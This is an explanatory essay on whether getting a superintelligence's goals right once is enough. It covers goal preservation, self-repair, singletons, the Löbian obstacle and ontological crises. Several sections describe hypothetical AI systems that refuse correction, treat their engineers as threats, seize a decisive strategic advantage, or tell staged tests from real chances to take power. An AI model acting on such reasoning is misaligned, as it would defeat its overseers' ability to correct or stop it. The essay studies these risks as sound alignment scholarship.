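# Perfect and partial alignment of a superintelligence: whether getting the goal right once is enough, and what happens if it is only partly right

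## What does it mean for a superintelligence to be perfectly aligned on the first attempt?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence pursue goals that people would endorse. Most of the work concerns systems that people can watch, correct and switch off. An older strand concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking and that people might be unable to correct once it is running. Some writers in this older strand hold that the outcome depends entirely on the goals of the first such system. They argue that a system with exactly the right goals would protect those goals and manage every later risk, so nobody would need to fix anything afterwards, but that slightly wrong goals may lead to an outcome about as bad as wholly wrong ones. Other researchers reject one or both of these claims, and much of the disagreement arises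 because people mean different things by "aligned".

### The basic terms

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts an AI as superintelligent only if it is vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible, which excludes games like noughts and crosses. Large organisations don't meet this standard. Carlsmith repeats the example of Microsoft in 2000, which would probably have played Go against the champion Lee Sedol not much better than its best single player. No grandmaster can beat the chess program on a phone, and a superintelligence would have the same margin over experts in chemistry, law, persuasion and software.

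A value function, or utility function, is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. A satnav contains a tiny one. It scores routes by minutes, so 40 beats 45, and the view from the road counts for nothing unless somebody put it in. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, use "value function" more narrowly, for an estimate of future reward.)

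Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system pushes the world towards the states its value function rates highest. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) explains goal-directed behaviour with a thermostat that turns on the cooling at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, steering the house towards 73. On a hot enough day it fails, because it can only switch the heating and cooling on and off. A machine with the same goal but more optimisation pressure might also brick up the windows and lock the family out so that nobody opens a door, which would keep the house at 73 much more reliably.

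A proxy is a measurable or trainable stand-in for what people want, as exam marks stand in for learning. Marks measure learning tolerably well until teachers and pupils start to aim for the marks themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) recounts how an AI that had learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners scored heavily by going in circles and never finished the race. He adds that maximising even an "almost" right proxy can be disastrous, a worry close to what other writers call the fragility of value.

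### Three things "perfectly aligned" can mean

A system is perfectly aligned in the strict sense if its value function ranks outcomes exactly as the intended one does, in every situation it could bring about. It is intent-aligned if it reliably tries to do what a given person or group wants, whatever that is, so a fully intent-aligned system can still serve a tyrant. People may also call a system aligned because it has passed every test so far. The test record is the only one of these properties that anyone can look up, and the other two have to be inferred from it.

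The inference from good behaviour to a good goal can fail. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that more powerful machines should then take the result as their built-in values. Suppose developers train such a system, but it comes to value the visual pattern of a smile. While its powers are ordinary, it can get more of the pattern only by pleasing people, so it passes every test. Once it can rearrange matter at will, it can pursue the same goal more easily by covering the planet with microscopic smiley faces, and it does.

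Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would read expressions more accurately than any human and would certainly not be fooled by tiny molecular pictures. This establishes that the machine could tell a smiley face from a happy person, but not that its goals would depend on the difference. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* replies that a program can easily tell two images apart by comparing pixels, and that the hard part is sorting new cases into the category the trainers had in mind when the training examples fit several categories equally well. That seems right, though it does not show that a system is likely to learn a wrong category. Hibbard's later design used expressions of human agreement to train the machine's recognition of happiness, which would catch the mistaken categories that people notice in time.

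### Aligned with what?

Perfect alignment in the strict sense assumes there is an intended value function, and Gabriel distinguishes six candidates. These can differ widely, as when a man who has promised himself to stop smoking tells a household robot to bring him "the packet from the table".

| Target | What the system does | What the smoker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Exactly what he says | The nearest packet, which holds seeds |
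| Intentions | What he means | His cigarettes |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | His cigarettes, and a standing order for more |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were well informed and thinking clearly | Probably a nicotine patch |
| Interests | What is good for him, whether or not he agrees | No cigarettes, and perhaps an empty cupboard |
| Values | What it morally ought to do | A decision that also counts the child asleep in the next room |

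Few researchers want a superintelligence to follow instructions literally, since this could give people what they asked for with disastrous results, as happened to King Midas. The survey *Position* (2024) notes that intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and that people can prefer things that hurt them or have preferences about how others should live. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since clicking on a link doesn't necessarily benefit the person who clicks. Preferences also adapt, so people who have had little may come to want little. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats all preferences as proxies that people construct from their values, norms and reasons. If that is correct, a machine could satisfy everyone's preferences perfectly and still fail to serve what those preferences stand for.

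The most ambitious target is idealised values, meaning the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. Yudkowsky calls one version of this coherent extrapolated volition. This target avoids locking today's mistakes into a machine, but nobody has ever observed such values.

Perfect alignment also depends on whose values count. Gabriel argues that the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could accept on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory. On that view, the intended value function depends partly on agreement between people, and until they agree, a machine has no exact target to match. He also doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whichever values they like later, because a system that learns by maximising reward fits some moral theories, especially utilitarianism, better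 than theories of rights.

### From "Friendly AI" to *Superintelligence*

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Five years later, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

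Yudkowsky turned these hints into a design problem in 2001. He called an AI "Friendly" if its goals were good for humanity. A perfect Friendly AI, he wrote, "creates zero risk" and does the right thing even if one of its programmers is wrong about what that is. A "truly perfect" one does so even if all of them are wrong. But he also wrote that programmer error is "nearly certain", so the design has to be able to recover from it. He split the work into content (which decisions are right), acquisition (how the AI learns which are right) and structure (why it would want to learn). If the AI can learn, he argued, mistakes in the content are only small risks.

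Yudkowsky's 2001 standard for "getting it right once" was zero *nonrecoverable* errors in the first version to surpass human intelligence. Its values could start out wrong, as long as the machinery for correcting them was sound. He planned for a leap to superintelligence within weeks or hours, partly as a safety margin and partly because he thought a very fast leap was the most likely course. Alex_Altair summarizes *Creating Friendly AI* as claiming that success "will assist us in handling any future problems".

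Yudkowsky later judged his younger self harshly. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that even after he took up Friendly AI, he did not emotionally believe that failure was possible, and he compares himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. His next major statement, a chapter in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, was more wary. The draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) opens with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The chapter dwells on systems that, like the smile-maximiser, seem to work in one setting but fail when the setting changes.

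Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the idea of instrumental goals from his 2012 paper. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had anticipated the idea in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), summarises it as the claim that a superintelligence with almost any final goal has reason to preserve itself, stop others from altering that goal, improve its own mind and gather resources. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI whose only task is to make paper clips and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paper clips. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore resist correction. By the same logic, it would also protect the right goal from being changed, and the hope of settling everything at the start draws on this.

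### Carlsmith's case against aiming for perfection

Carlsmith thinks this tradition uses the wrong standard for success. He defines failure as losing control to AIs that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended. These AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, and humans are sidelined or dead. In his sense, people have solved the alignment problem if they avoid that outcome, build superintelligent agents and can safely use the agents' main abilities. He distinguishes this from several stricter standards.

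Safety at all scales would mean being able to proceed safely to the most powerful AI possible. Permanent safety would mean that no loss of control ever happens afterwards. Complete alignment, his term for something very near perfect alignment, would mean AIs that fully share the values people would endorse in the limit of reflection. This would count even if the designers only pointed the system at that process of reflection and never wrote down its results. One of these conditions can hold without the others. For example, a world in which nobody builds more powerful AI could be permanently safe without any completely aligned AI.

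Carlsmith reconstructs why complete alignment has seemed necessary. On this argument, a superintelligence with long-term goals will by default be impossible to contain. Outside barriers won't hold it, inner rules such as "don't lie" won't restrain it, and it won't accept correction. It will therefore pursue its goals to the extreme. Human values are so fragile that pursuing even slightly different goals to the extreme would leave a worthless future, so its goals have to be exactly right.

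The argument needs every one of its steps to hold, and he takes none of them for granted. He thinks that limiting a superintelligence's options probably has a role to play, as does including rules of conduct among its motives. Giving up on correction seems to him a mistake. He finds the extreme version of fragility counterintuitive, though he admits he does not know which milder version is true. He also denies that the main benefits require complete alignment. He most wants safe, superintelligent help with the next steps, such as making the following generation of AIs safe. If the helpers report that they cannot find a safe way to go further, unaided humans would not have found one either. Wanting to secure the whole future in advance seems to him like an attempt to "grip too hard".

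Most of this avoids assuming the premises of the older argument but does not refute them, and Carlsmith does not claim that it does. He acknowledges a drawback of his lower standard, which is that someone could solve the problem in his sense and still lose control soon afterwards, for instance to a more reckless rival's AI. The standard still requires his helpers to be willing to keep later systems safe and open to correction, a form of what the field calls corrigibility.

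### Choosing the goal and limiting the system

There are two broad ways to make a superintelligence safe: choosing its goal well, or containing it by limiting what it can do or reach, whatever its goal. Druzin and colleagues treat these as separate problems, alignment and control, and consider each combination. The outcome is good if the system is aligned and under control. A misaligned system under control sometimes acts against people, but they can then modify it. If an aligned system is beyond control, it continues to promote human welfare, but humanity no longer has a say. The outcome is catastrophic if the system is both misaligned and beyond control.

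They rank the aligned but uncontrolled system above the misaligned but controlled one, and describe alignment as a failsafe for when control is lost. That ranking depends on treating alignment as all or nothing. Their scheme has no category for a system beyond control whose goal is 95 per cent right, which is the case the two camps disagree about most. Corrigibility doesn't fit neatly either, because it is a feature of a system's motives that keeps the system under control.

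### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first time people run a system that they could not stop or correct if its goals were wrong. Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot train a system out of lethal behaviour by letting it misbehave and then penalising it, because nobody would survive to do so. They have to train and test systems weak enough to stop, and trust that the good behaviour carries over to one they cannot stop. Engineers in other fields also extrapolate from tests, with varying confidence. Carmakers can crash near-exact copies of the cars they sell, but satellite builders can only approximate space on the ground, and many satellites fail. A superintelligence may be harder to test than a satellite, since it might be able to tell a staged opportunity to seize power from a real one.

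Yudkowsky illustrates the worry with invented numbers. In his example, two dozen things change between the conditions in which people observe a failure and the conditions in which the failure kills them. Twelve of the changes give early signs, testers foresee six more and trigger them deliberately, and six come as surprises. A third of the solutions that worked in testing break, and he thinks that is enough to lose everything.

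His critics mostly grant that there is only one first try, but they think people can learn a good deal before it. If AIs become capable gradually, the changes should tend to arrive one at a time. If systems start plotting while they are still much worse than people at most things, developers can catch them, try remedies and see which ones work. Some critics also dispute the arithmetic. If several independent monitors watch a system and any one of them can trigger a shutdown, only one has to work, so it is more than enough if two-thirds of them survive.

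Yudkowsky replies that the important thresholds, such as AIs outthinking any individual, outthinking humanity and writing their own successors, may come close together, and that companies in a race will not stop to fix each fault as it appears. At least one of his critics agrees about the spacing. They disagree more deeply about whether systems near the threshold will already be working against their testers. If they are, a clean test record is almost worthless as evidence, but otherwise there is much less reason to expect disaster at that point.

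Having only one critical try does not by itself mean that the goal must be perfect. Yudkowsky has said he would accept a system that performed one major feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he doubts present methods can achieve even that. In his view, exact values become necessary under a more ambitious plan, in which people build a machine that wants precisely what they would want on reflection and then let it run without further human input.

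## Why might perfect alignment at the start settle everything that follows?

The argument that a right goal settles everything later has four premises, all about the first superintelligence. In the strongest terms its holders could use, it goes like this:

1. A superintelligence could bring about almost any outcome it chose, so its values decide which outcome people get.
2. It keeps those values when it rewrites itself or builds a successor, because it judges every change by the values it has now.
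3. It finds and repairs its own faults better than people could, because it is better than people at that kind of work too.
4. It can prevent or manage dangers from elsewhere, including AIs that other people build later.

If the goal is right at the start, it stays right and the system deals with whatever else goes wrong, so people need to get the goal right only once.

Bostrom's short 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to stating this idea in one place. He finds it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and he concludes that the entire human future may depend on the choice of the superintelligence's top goal.

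### Values and power

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) opens with a scenario in which extraterrestrials visit Earth. They would almost certainly be far more intelligent than people, and the human future would depend entirely on what they wanted. A superintelligence would put people in much the same position, except that people get to build it and may be able to influence its goals.

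Getting the goal right at the start matters only if intelligence doesn't produce good values by itself. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that it doesn't. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, a system could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a system could use all of that skill to count grains of sand. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

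Some philosophers reply that a superintelligence is supposed to exceed people in every domain of interest, including ethics, so it would see that turning the planet into paper clips is wrong. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, but he answers that a machine could lack the faculty needed for full understanding and still plan superbly. This shows that a clever machine with bad values is possible, though it leaves open how likely one is. And if the critics were right, nobody would have to align a superintelligence at all, so their objection does not support the view that the goal matters but getting it right once is not enough.

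### Why a system would keep its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains why. A system has a strong reason to improve its own software, because it will then perform better at everything it does. But if the change subtly alters its goals, it will from then on do the wrong thing by its current goals. It therefore has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, make its goals explicit, and guard them. Otherwise, an agent that loves books might take a suggestion from an arsonist and end up burning them.

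Bostrom made the same point using friendship as an example. A real friend wants to go on caring about you, so someone who tries to make himself want to hurt you was never your friend. In a later paper, he added that the argument covers only final goals. A system will still drop subgoals in response to new information, as a traveller drops a route on learning that the bridge is out. He thinks keeping the final goal is in a sense more basic than survival, because software can copy itself, and a system might accept deletion if a copy with the same goal carried on.

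Suppose a system values preserving books, and its engineers offer it two upgrades that would make it faster by the same amount. The first leaves its values alone, and the system predicts a future that scores 100 on its value function. The second also changes its values so that it prefers tidy, empty shelves. The changed system would throw most of the books away, and that future scores 20. The changed system's own value function might give the same future 500, but the system makes the choice using its present value function, so it compares 20 with 100 and refuses the second upgrade.

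A system with value function V picks whichever change to itself gives the highest expected value of V. Its successor's values matter only because they affect what the successor would do. The system would therefore agree to have its values altered if it expected the result to score higher on V. For example, a system that values saving books would agree to become one that values tidy shelves if the shelf-tidier were so capable that it happened to save more books.

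The exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom list are mostly cases of this kind, where changing a system's goals serves the goals it already has. A system might trim a part of its value function that takes up a lot of storage and will almost never matter. It might have started out with the goal of becoming compassionate. It might give itself a sincere desire for revenge and show this to other agents to deter attacks. Or it might come to value keeping promises as an end in itself, so that others will make deals with it. Omohundro calls these "odd cases", which seems fair for the storage problem, but revenge and promises matter whenever a system has to deal with others of similar power. In a world with many such systems, the most successful might be those that changed their goals to suit the others around them.

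How a system treats risky upgrades depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a system scores 100 and is offered an upgrade with a 90 per cent chance of doubling its score and a 10 per cent chance of corrupting its values, which would cut the score to 20. The expected score is 182, so a system that looked only one step ahead would take the gamble. After ten such gambles, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of still having its original values. A system that looked further ahead would foresee this and check each change for as long as necessary, provided that no rival was catching up. Preserving a goal is also a technical problem, which a system could fail to solve even if it wanted to. Bostrom allows for this when he writes that a friendly superintelligence will stay friendly, "or at least not … deliberately rid itself of its friendliness".

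People don't seem to behave like this. They let their values drift, and they decide to have children while expecting parenthood to change what they care about. Bostrom accepts that his reasoning need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and perhaps no top goal. He takes this as a reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit top goal.

Omohundro expects advanced systems to end up with consistent goals whether or not anybody designs them that way, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Bostrom is less sure that the pressure toward consistency is so strong. An agent with somewhat incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and correcting them takes effort. If he is right, a system could become very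 capable and still lack a definite goal that it would have reason to protect.

### Repairing its own faults

A perfectly aligned system could still be wrong about the world. Suppose it believes that a drug is safe when it isn't. Because it cares about the patients, it has every reason to run more trials and look for signs of harm without being told to. It has the same reason to fix a bug in its planning software or a gap in its knowledge of law. Alex_Altair, summarising Yudkowsky's 2001 design for a Friendly AI, describes a system that can correct mistaken subgoals by learning more and fix errors in its own source code.

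Bostrom extends this to ethics, arguing that a superintelligence would answer moral questions more accurately than people do, insofar as reasoning can answer them. People could ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. They could also ask it to work out what they meant by a badly worded request.

None of this helps if the final goal is wrong. The smile-maximiser described earlier could check every line of its own code and find nothing it had reason to fix, because the code produces smiles very well. So, on this argument, people have to set the goal themselves, though they can leave almost everything else to the machine.

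Yudkowsky wanted the system to treat its goals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is, so that it would regard a correction as a discovery. If it instead treated its present goals as correct by definition, any change to them would conflict with them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give a good reason for wanting a system that accepts correction. If the ancient Greeks had built the first superintelligence with their own values as its final goal, slavery might have become permanent, and people today are presumably still far from moral perfection. The "right goal" in this tradition is therefore often a procedure for finding people's idealised values, and people would still have to specify that procedure correctly.

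A system can also be much better than people at finding faults and still not be good enough, because the mistakes it does make can do more harm, just as a surgeon's can do more harm than a first-aider's. Bostrom himself warns that artificial minds might avoid some human errors while making others that "not even the most hapless human would make".

### The singleton and the decisive lead

Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would have to deal with people and the other machines they build. According to the argument, the first superintelligence could do this by becoming a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a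 dictatorship or a friendly superintelligence. It might enforce only a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons, and otherwise be almost undetectable.

A project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are great enough for it to dominate the world completely. (A participant quotes this definition from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book run by KatjaGrace (2014).) The advantage is a lead over everyone else. If the leader uses it to stop others from catching up, the result is a singleton.

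One reason to expect such a lead is that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might, as Bostrom suggests, take days rather than years. Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe two ways this could happen. An AI that is as good as people at designing AIs can improve itself, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. There may also be so much cheap computing power available when somebody finds the right software that copies of the AI could soon outnumber humanity. Bostrom expects such a system to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. Even a short lead could therefore be very important, and according to a blogger's chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), some months could be enough.

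The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world, so a country with such an advantage may not use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that much of what holds humans back would not apply to a machine. For example, people are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A system that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it if the prize were slightly larger. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* also makes the comparison with nuclear weapons, and adds that whoever gets superintelligence first might use it for a bloodless change of regime, which even a scrupulous leader might find tempting.

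In the reading-group discussion, one participant argues that a project would not need to outproduce the rest of the world. It could aim to dominate something smaller, such as the armies of every country in the northern hemisphere, or steal what it didn't produce. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is sceptical. A project with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output, and with a thousandfold gain it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thinks others would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than to let it steal theirs without serious repercussions. He agrees with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could give somebody a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

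Another debate is about Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Critics reply that the Spaniards also had smallpox and large numbers of local allies. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo responds that an AI could recruit allies too, by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a takeover as robots against humans, but it does not show that an AI would start with a large enough lead, which is the main point of disagreement.

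### Why one right system might need to be the only one

Bostrom lists dangers that a friendly singleton could manage, including arms races, a scramble for resources in space, and one group using a technological lead to harm everyone else. In his 2003 essay, he argues that if advanced nanotechnology arrives before superintelligence, people have to survive both. If superintelligence arrives first and goes well, it can help with nanotechnology, so people face only one of the two dangers without help. He concludes that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which follows only if taking care doesn't delay superintelligence until after nanotechnology arrives.

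Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, adds a less obvious danger: competition can erode values even if nobody attacks anyone. Some values are easy to give to machines, or at least their holders think so. A person who wants to fill the universe with the simplest possible pleasure can give an AI that goal and move ahead. A person who wants a future with friendship, art and justice has to wait until somebody knows how to make an AI care about those things. Each time AI advances sharply, the careful people stop to work out how to control the new kind of system, and the others don't. Dai argues that control research can't easily be done in advance, because much of it depends on how the new systems work. The careful people might therefore end up with a tiny share of all resources, even if they keep everything they already own.

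A small difference in growth rates would be enough for hasty people to overtake careful ones. Suppose the careful start with 99 per cent of all resources and grow them by 5 per cent a year, while the hasty start with 1 per cent and grow them by 6. After 500 years the hasty own more than half. Dai thinks only a singleton could stop this. One reply is that the problem is how much caution slows people down, rather than how many competitors there are. If controlling a new system took no longer than building it, the careful would not fall behind. Dai doubts that anyone could speed up control research that much, and the disagreement is over that empirical question.

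*Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a later chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a "wise" singleton, meaning one that is patient, careful about risks to its own survival and free of opponents. Human intelligence would apparently be enough for such a singleton to take over much of the reachable universe. If so, the argument depends heavily on the absence of rivals, and superior intelligence matters largely as a way to reach that position.

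### How much of this is prediction

| Premise | What kind of claim it is | What it assumes about the first system's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Its values decide what it does with its power | Conceptual, if intelligence means skill at reaching goals; that the system will have definite values is a prediction | Enough power over people for its values to decide the outcome |
| 2. It keeps its values | Conceptual as to motive, for a system with a clear final goal; that it will succeed is a prediction | Enough time to check each change, and no rival worth changing its goals for |
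| 3. It repairs its own faults better than people could | Nearly true by the definition of superintelligence; that it will repair them well enough is a prediction | A lead over people, though not necessarily over other AIs |
| 4. It manages dangers from elsewhere | A prediction throughout | A lead over everyone, large enough to turn into lasting control |

The argument works only if all four premises hold. They are not independent, because a long lead over rivals makes several of them more likely to hold. A system that is years ahead can spend months testing an upgrade, has nobody to bargain with, and can stop a dangerous project before it starts. If its rivals are only a few weeks behind, it may have to accept upgrades it hasn't fully checked or change its goals to win allies. Bostrom concedes that his reasoning about what a superintelligence would want becomes complicated, in ways not yet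 fully understood, when the superintelligence can't rule out that others like it exist.

### The same argument with the wrong goal

Premises 2, 3 and 4 don't require the goal to be good. Suppose the engineers meant to build a system that looks after readers, and built the book-lover by mistake. They notice and offer it a correction. The system predicts that its corrected successor would sell rare books to pay for literacy classes, scores that future at 20, and refuses, just as it refused the shelf-tidier. It repairs any fault that makes it worse at hoarding books. It also prevents outside dangers, which now include its engineers, because they might build a second system with the right goal.

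If that system is also a singleton, nobody outside it can correct its mistakes. When a country adopts a ruinous policy, other countries may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. Bostrom observes that none of these checks would work against a bad singleton: "All the eggs are in one basket." He adds that good enough surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. The mistake could also be subtler than a goal of making paper clips. His earlier essay mentions a superintelligence that serves only the people who commissioned it, and a "false utopia" that looks desirable today but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

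A wrong goal may well be harder to change than a right one. One of Bostrom's reasons for an agent to change its own goals is that others have preferences about what those goals should be. A system that cared about people might give weight to those preferences for their own sake, and might stay open to revision because people wanted a say. A system whose goal was to hoard books would do so only as a tactic.

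People who accept all this set a very high standard for the first attempt. Wei Dai's post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects that a well-run team would demand very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Yudkowsky calls this "halt, melt, and catch fire". Dai doubts that philosophy can meet such a standard, because philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but fully solved almost none of their significant problems. Bostrom suggests that the machine could do the philosophy itself. People would then not have to find the final answers, but they would still have to tell the machine, correctly and before it starts, what counts as a final answer.

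## Could a perfectly aligned system still go wrong by itself?

Suppose people specify the right goal, and the first superintelligence starts out with it and has no rivals. It has strong reason to keep the goal and to repair its own faults. But getting the goal right once is enough only if the system succeeds at both for as long as it runs. Critics have suggested several ways it might fail even if nobody interferes.

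### Trusting a successor

The system will probably try to build better versions of itself, and it needs assurance that they will keep its goal. A very careful system might demand proof. For example, a system running a chemical plant might open a valve only when it has proved that this is safe. If it plans to hand over to a faster version that follows the same rule, it can't check that version's future decisions one by one, because then it wouldn't need a successor. It has to reason more generally that the successor acts only after proving an action safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions are therefore safe.

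The problem is with "whatever it proves is true". In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of proof can establish "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. So if the parent could prove that a successor with the same rules of proof is always right, it could also prove that every valve is safe to open, including the one that would fill the site with chlorine. A parent that reasons soundly can therefore never prove this about such a successor. It can prove it about a successor with weaker rules, but that successor can do the same only for one with still weaker rules, and eventually the rules are too weak to prove it about any further successor.

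This is the Löbian obstacle. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky presents his work on it with Marcello Herreshoff up to 2013. An agent "tiles" if it will approve successors much like itself, as one tile repeats across a floor. The two found technical ways around the obstacle, but they say these only partly address the underlying puzzles.

By itself, the obstacle would leave a careful system stuck. The system would still have the right goal, but no successor it was willing to build. The danger is that it might then lower its standards.

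People trust their future selves without proving anything, so perhaps a machine could too. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would tile. Logical induction, a method published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to unsettled mathematical statements, made partial progress. A machine that used it could, on the whole, trust its own later probabilities, but that doesn't guarantee it would approve of its later decisions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists a post on this problem called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

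Demski and colleagues sketch some results about when an agent trusts its later self, meaning that it would rather not modify that self when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to act as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting before it knew what situation it would face. Suppose such an agent chooses its entire plan at once. For any plan that involves rewriting itself, there is another that leads to the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If rewards depend only on behaviour, and not on how the agent thinks, the two plans score equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no real agent could plan everything in advance, and one that did would not be trusting a later self whose choices it couldn't predict.

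An agent that makes one choice at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, wipes its memory of the choice, and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self is 80 per cent likely to press red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red, although two greens would have been best. This gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself. To prove that it won't want to, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never faces such traps, and they say the resulting trust rests on a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption. They then look for weaker assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of informal notes that builds on their work, finds that if the agent misjudges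 what its later self will choose, the error is added to the final result rather than multiplied, but the error still has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

All these results are about whether an agent wants to change, given its own beliefs. An agent with false beliefs about its successor could satisfy every theorem and still build the wrong successor.

### When the picture of the world changes

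The case for goal preservation assumes that a system can score every future it considers. In some cases it may not be able to, as de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out. Imagine a machine that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal now concerns things that its best picture of the world doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. (An ontology is an agent's model of what exists and what states it can be in.)

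He proposes translating the goal into the new model. A program matches each state in the new model to the state in the old model that it most resembles, or to a mixture of several, and gives the new state the corresponding score. If U is the old value function and φ maps new states to old ones, a new state s gets the score U(φ(s)), averaged where φ gives a mixture. Two states resemble each other if the same actions lead from them to similar states and the agent would sense similar things in them. The program also looks for a map in the other direction and chooses both maps so that each model predicts the other's behaviour with as little error as possible.

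De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. In the agent's initial model, the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand on the one at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that there are five squares. The best result from ten runs of the program matched the old ends with the new ends, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The new middle square was treated as roughly half the old second square and half the old third.

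The same translation could go wrong with a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old second square, the translation would give the new second square a score of 1 and the middle square a score of about 0.5, but the original goal doesn't determine whether the middle square should count for half. The right-hand end has an obvious counterpart in the new model, but much of what people care about may not. If a machine copies somebody's mind and destroys the body, the goal of keeping people alive may not settle whether anyone has died. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, and it is too slow for large ones.

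He rejects defining the goal by what the agent senses. That would be easier, because the list of possible sensations stays the same, but people want the machine to change the world, and a machine that cared only about its sensations might tamper with its own sensors.

A crisis of this kind need not be a disaster. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* page notes that a system might completely lose its ability to understand the world, and so pose no threat. Or it might reinterpret its goal in a way that people notice and can safely fix. The worrying case is a change in the goal that nobody detects until it does harm.

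People go through such crises too, and they kept caring about their families after learning that bodies are mostly empty space. A machine that had learned its values from many examples, rather than from a list of states, might carry them over in the same way. De Blanc suggests studying how people do this. But the human record is only modestly reassuring, because those discoveries left families and houses as easy to recognise as before, and a superintelligence might discover things that make what it values harder to recognise.

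A system that is perfectly aligned in the strict sense can't fail like this, because it ranks outcomes correctly in every situation it could bring about. A system that ranked them wrongly after learning quantum physics was never perfectly aligned. But to build a perfectly aligned system, its builders would have to specify at the start a goal that would still make sense under theories of the world that nobody has yet.

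### When people's values change

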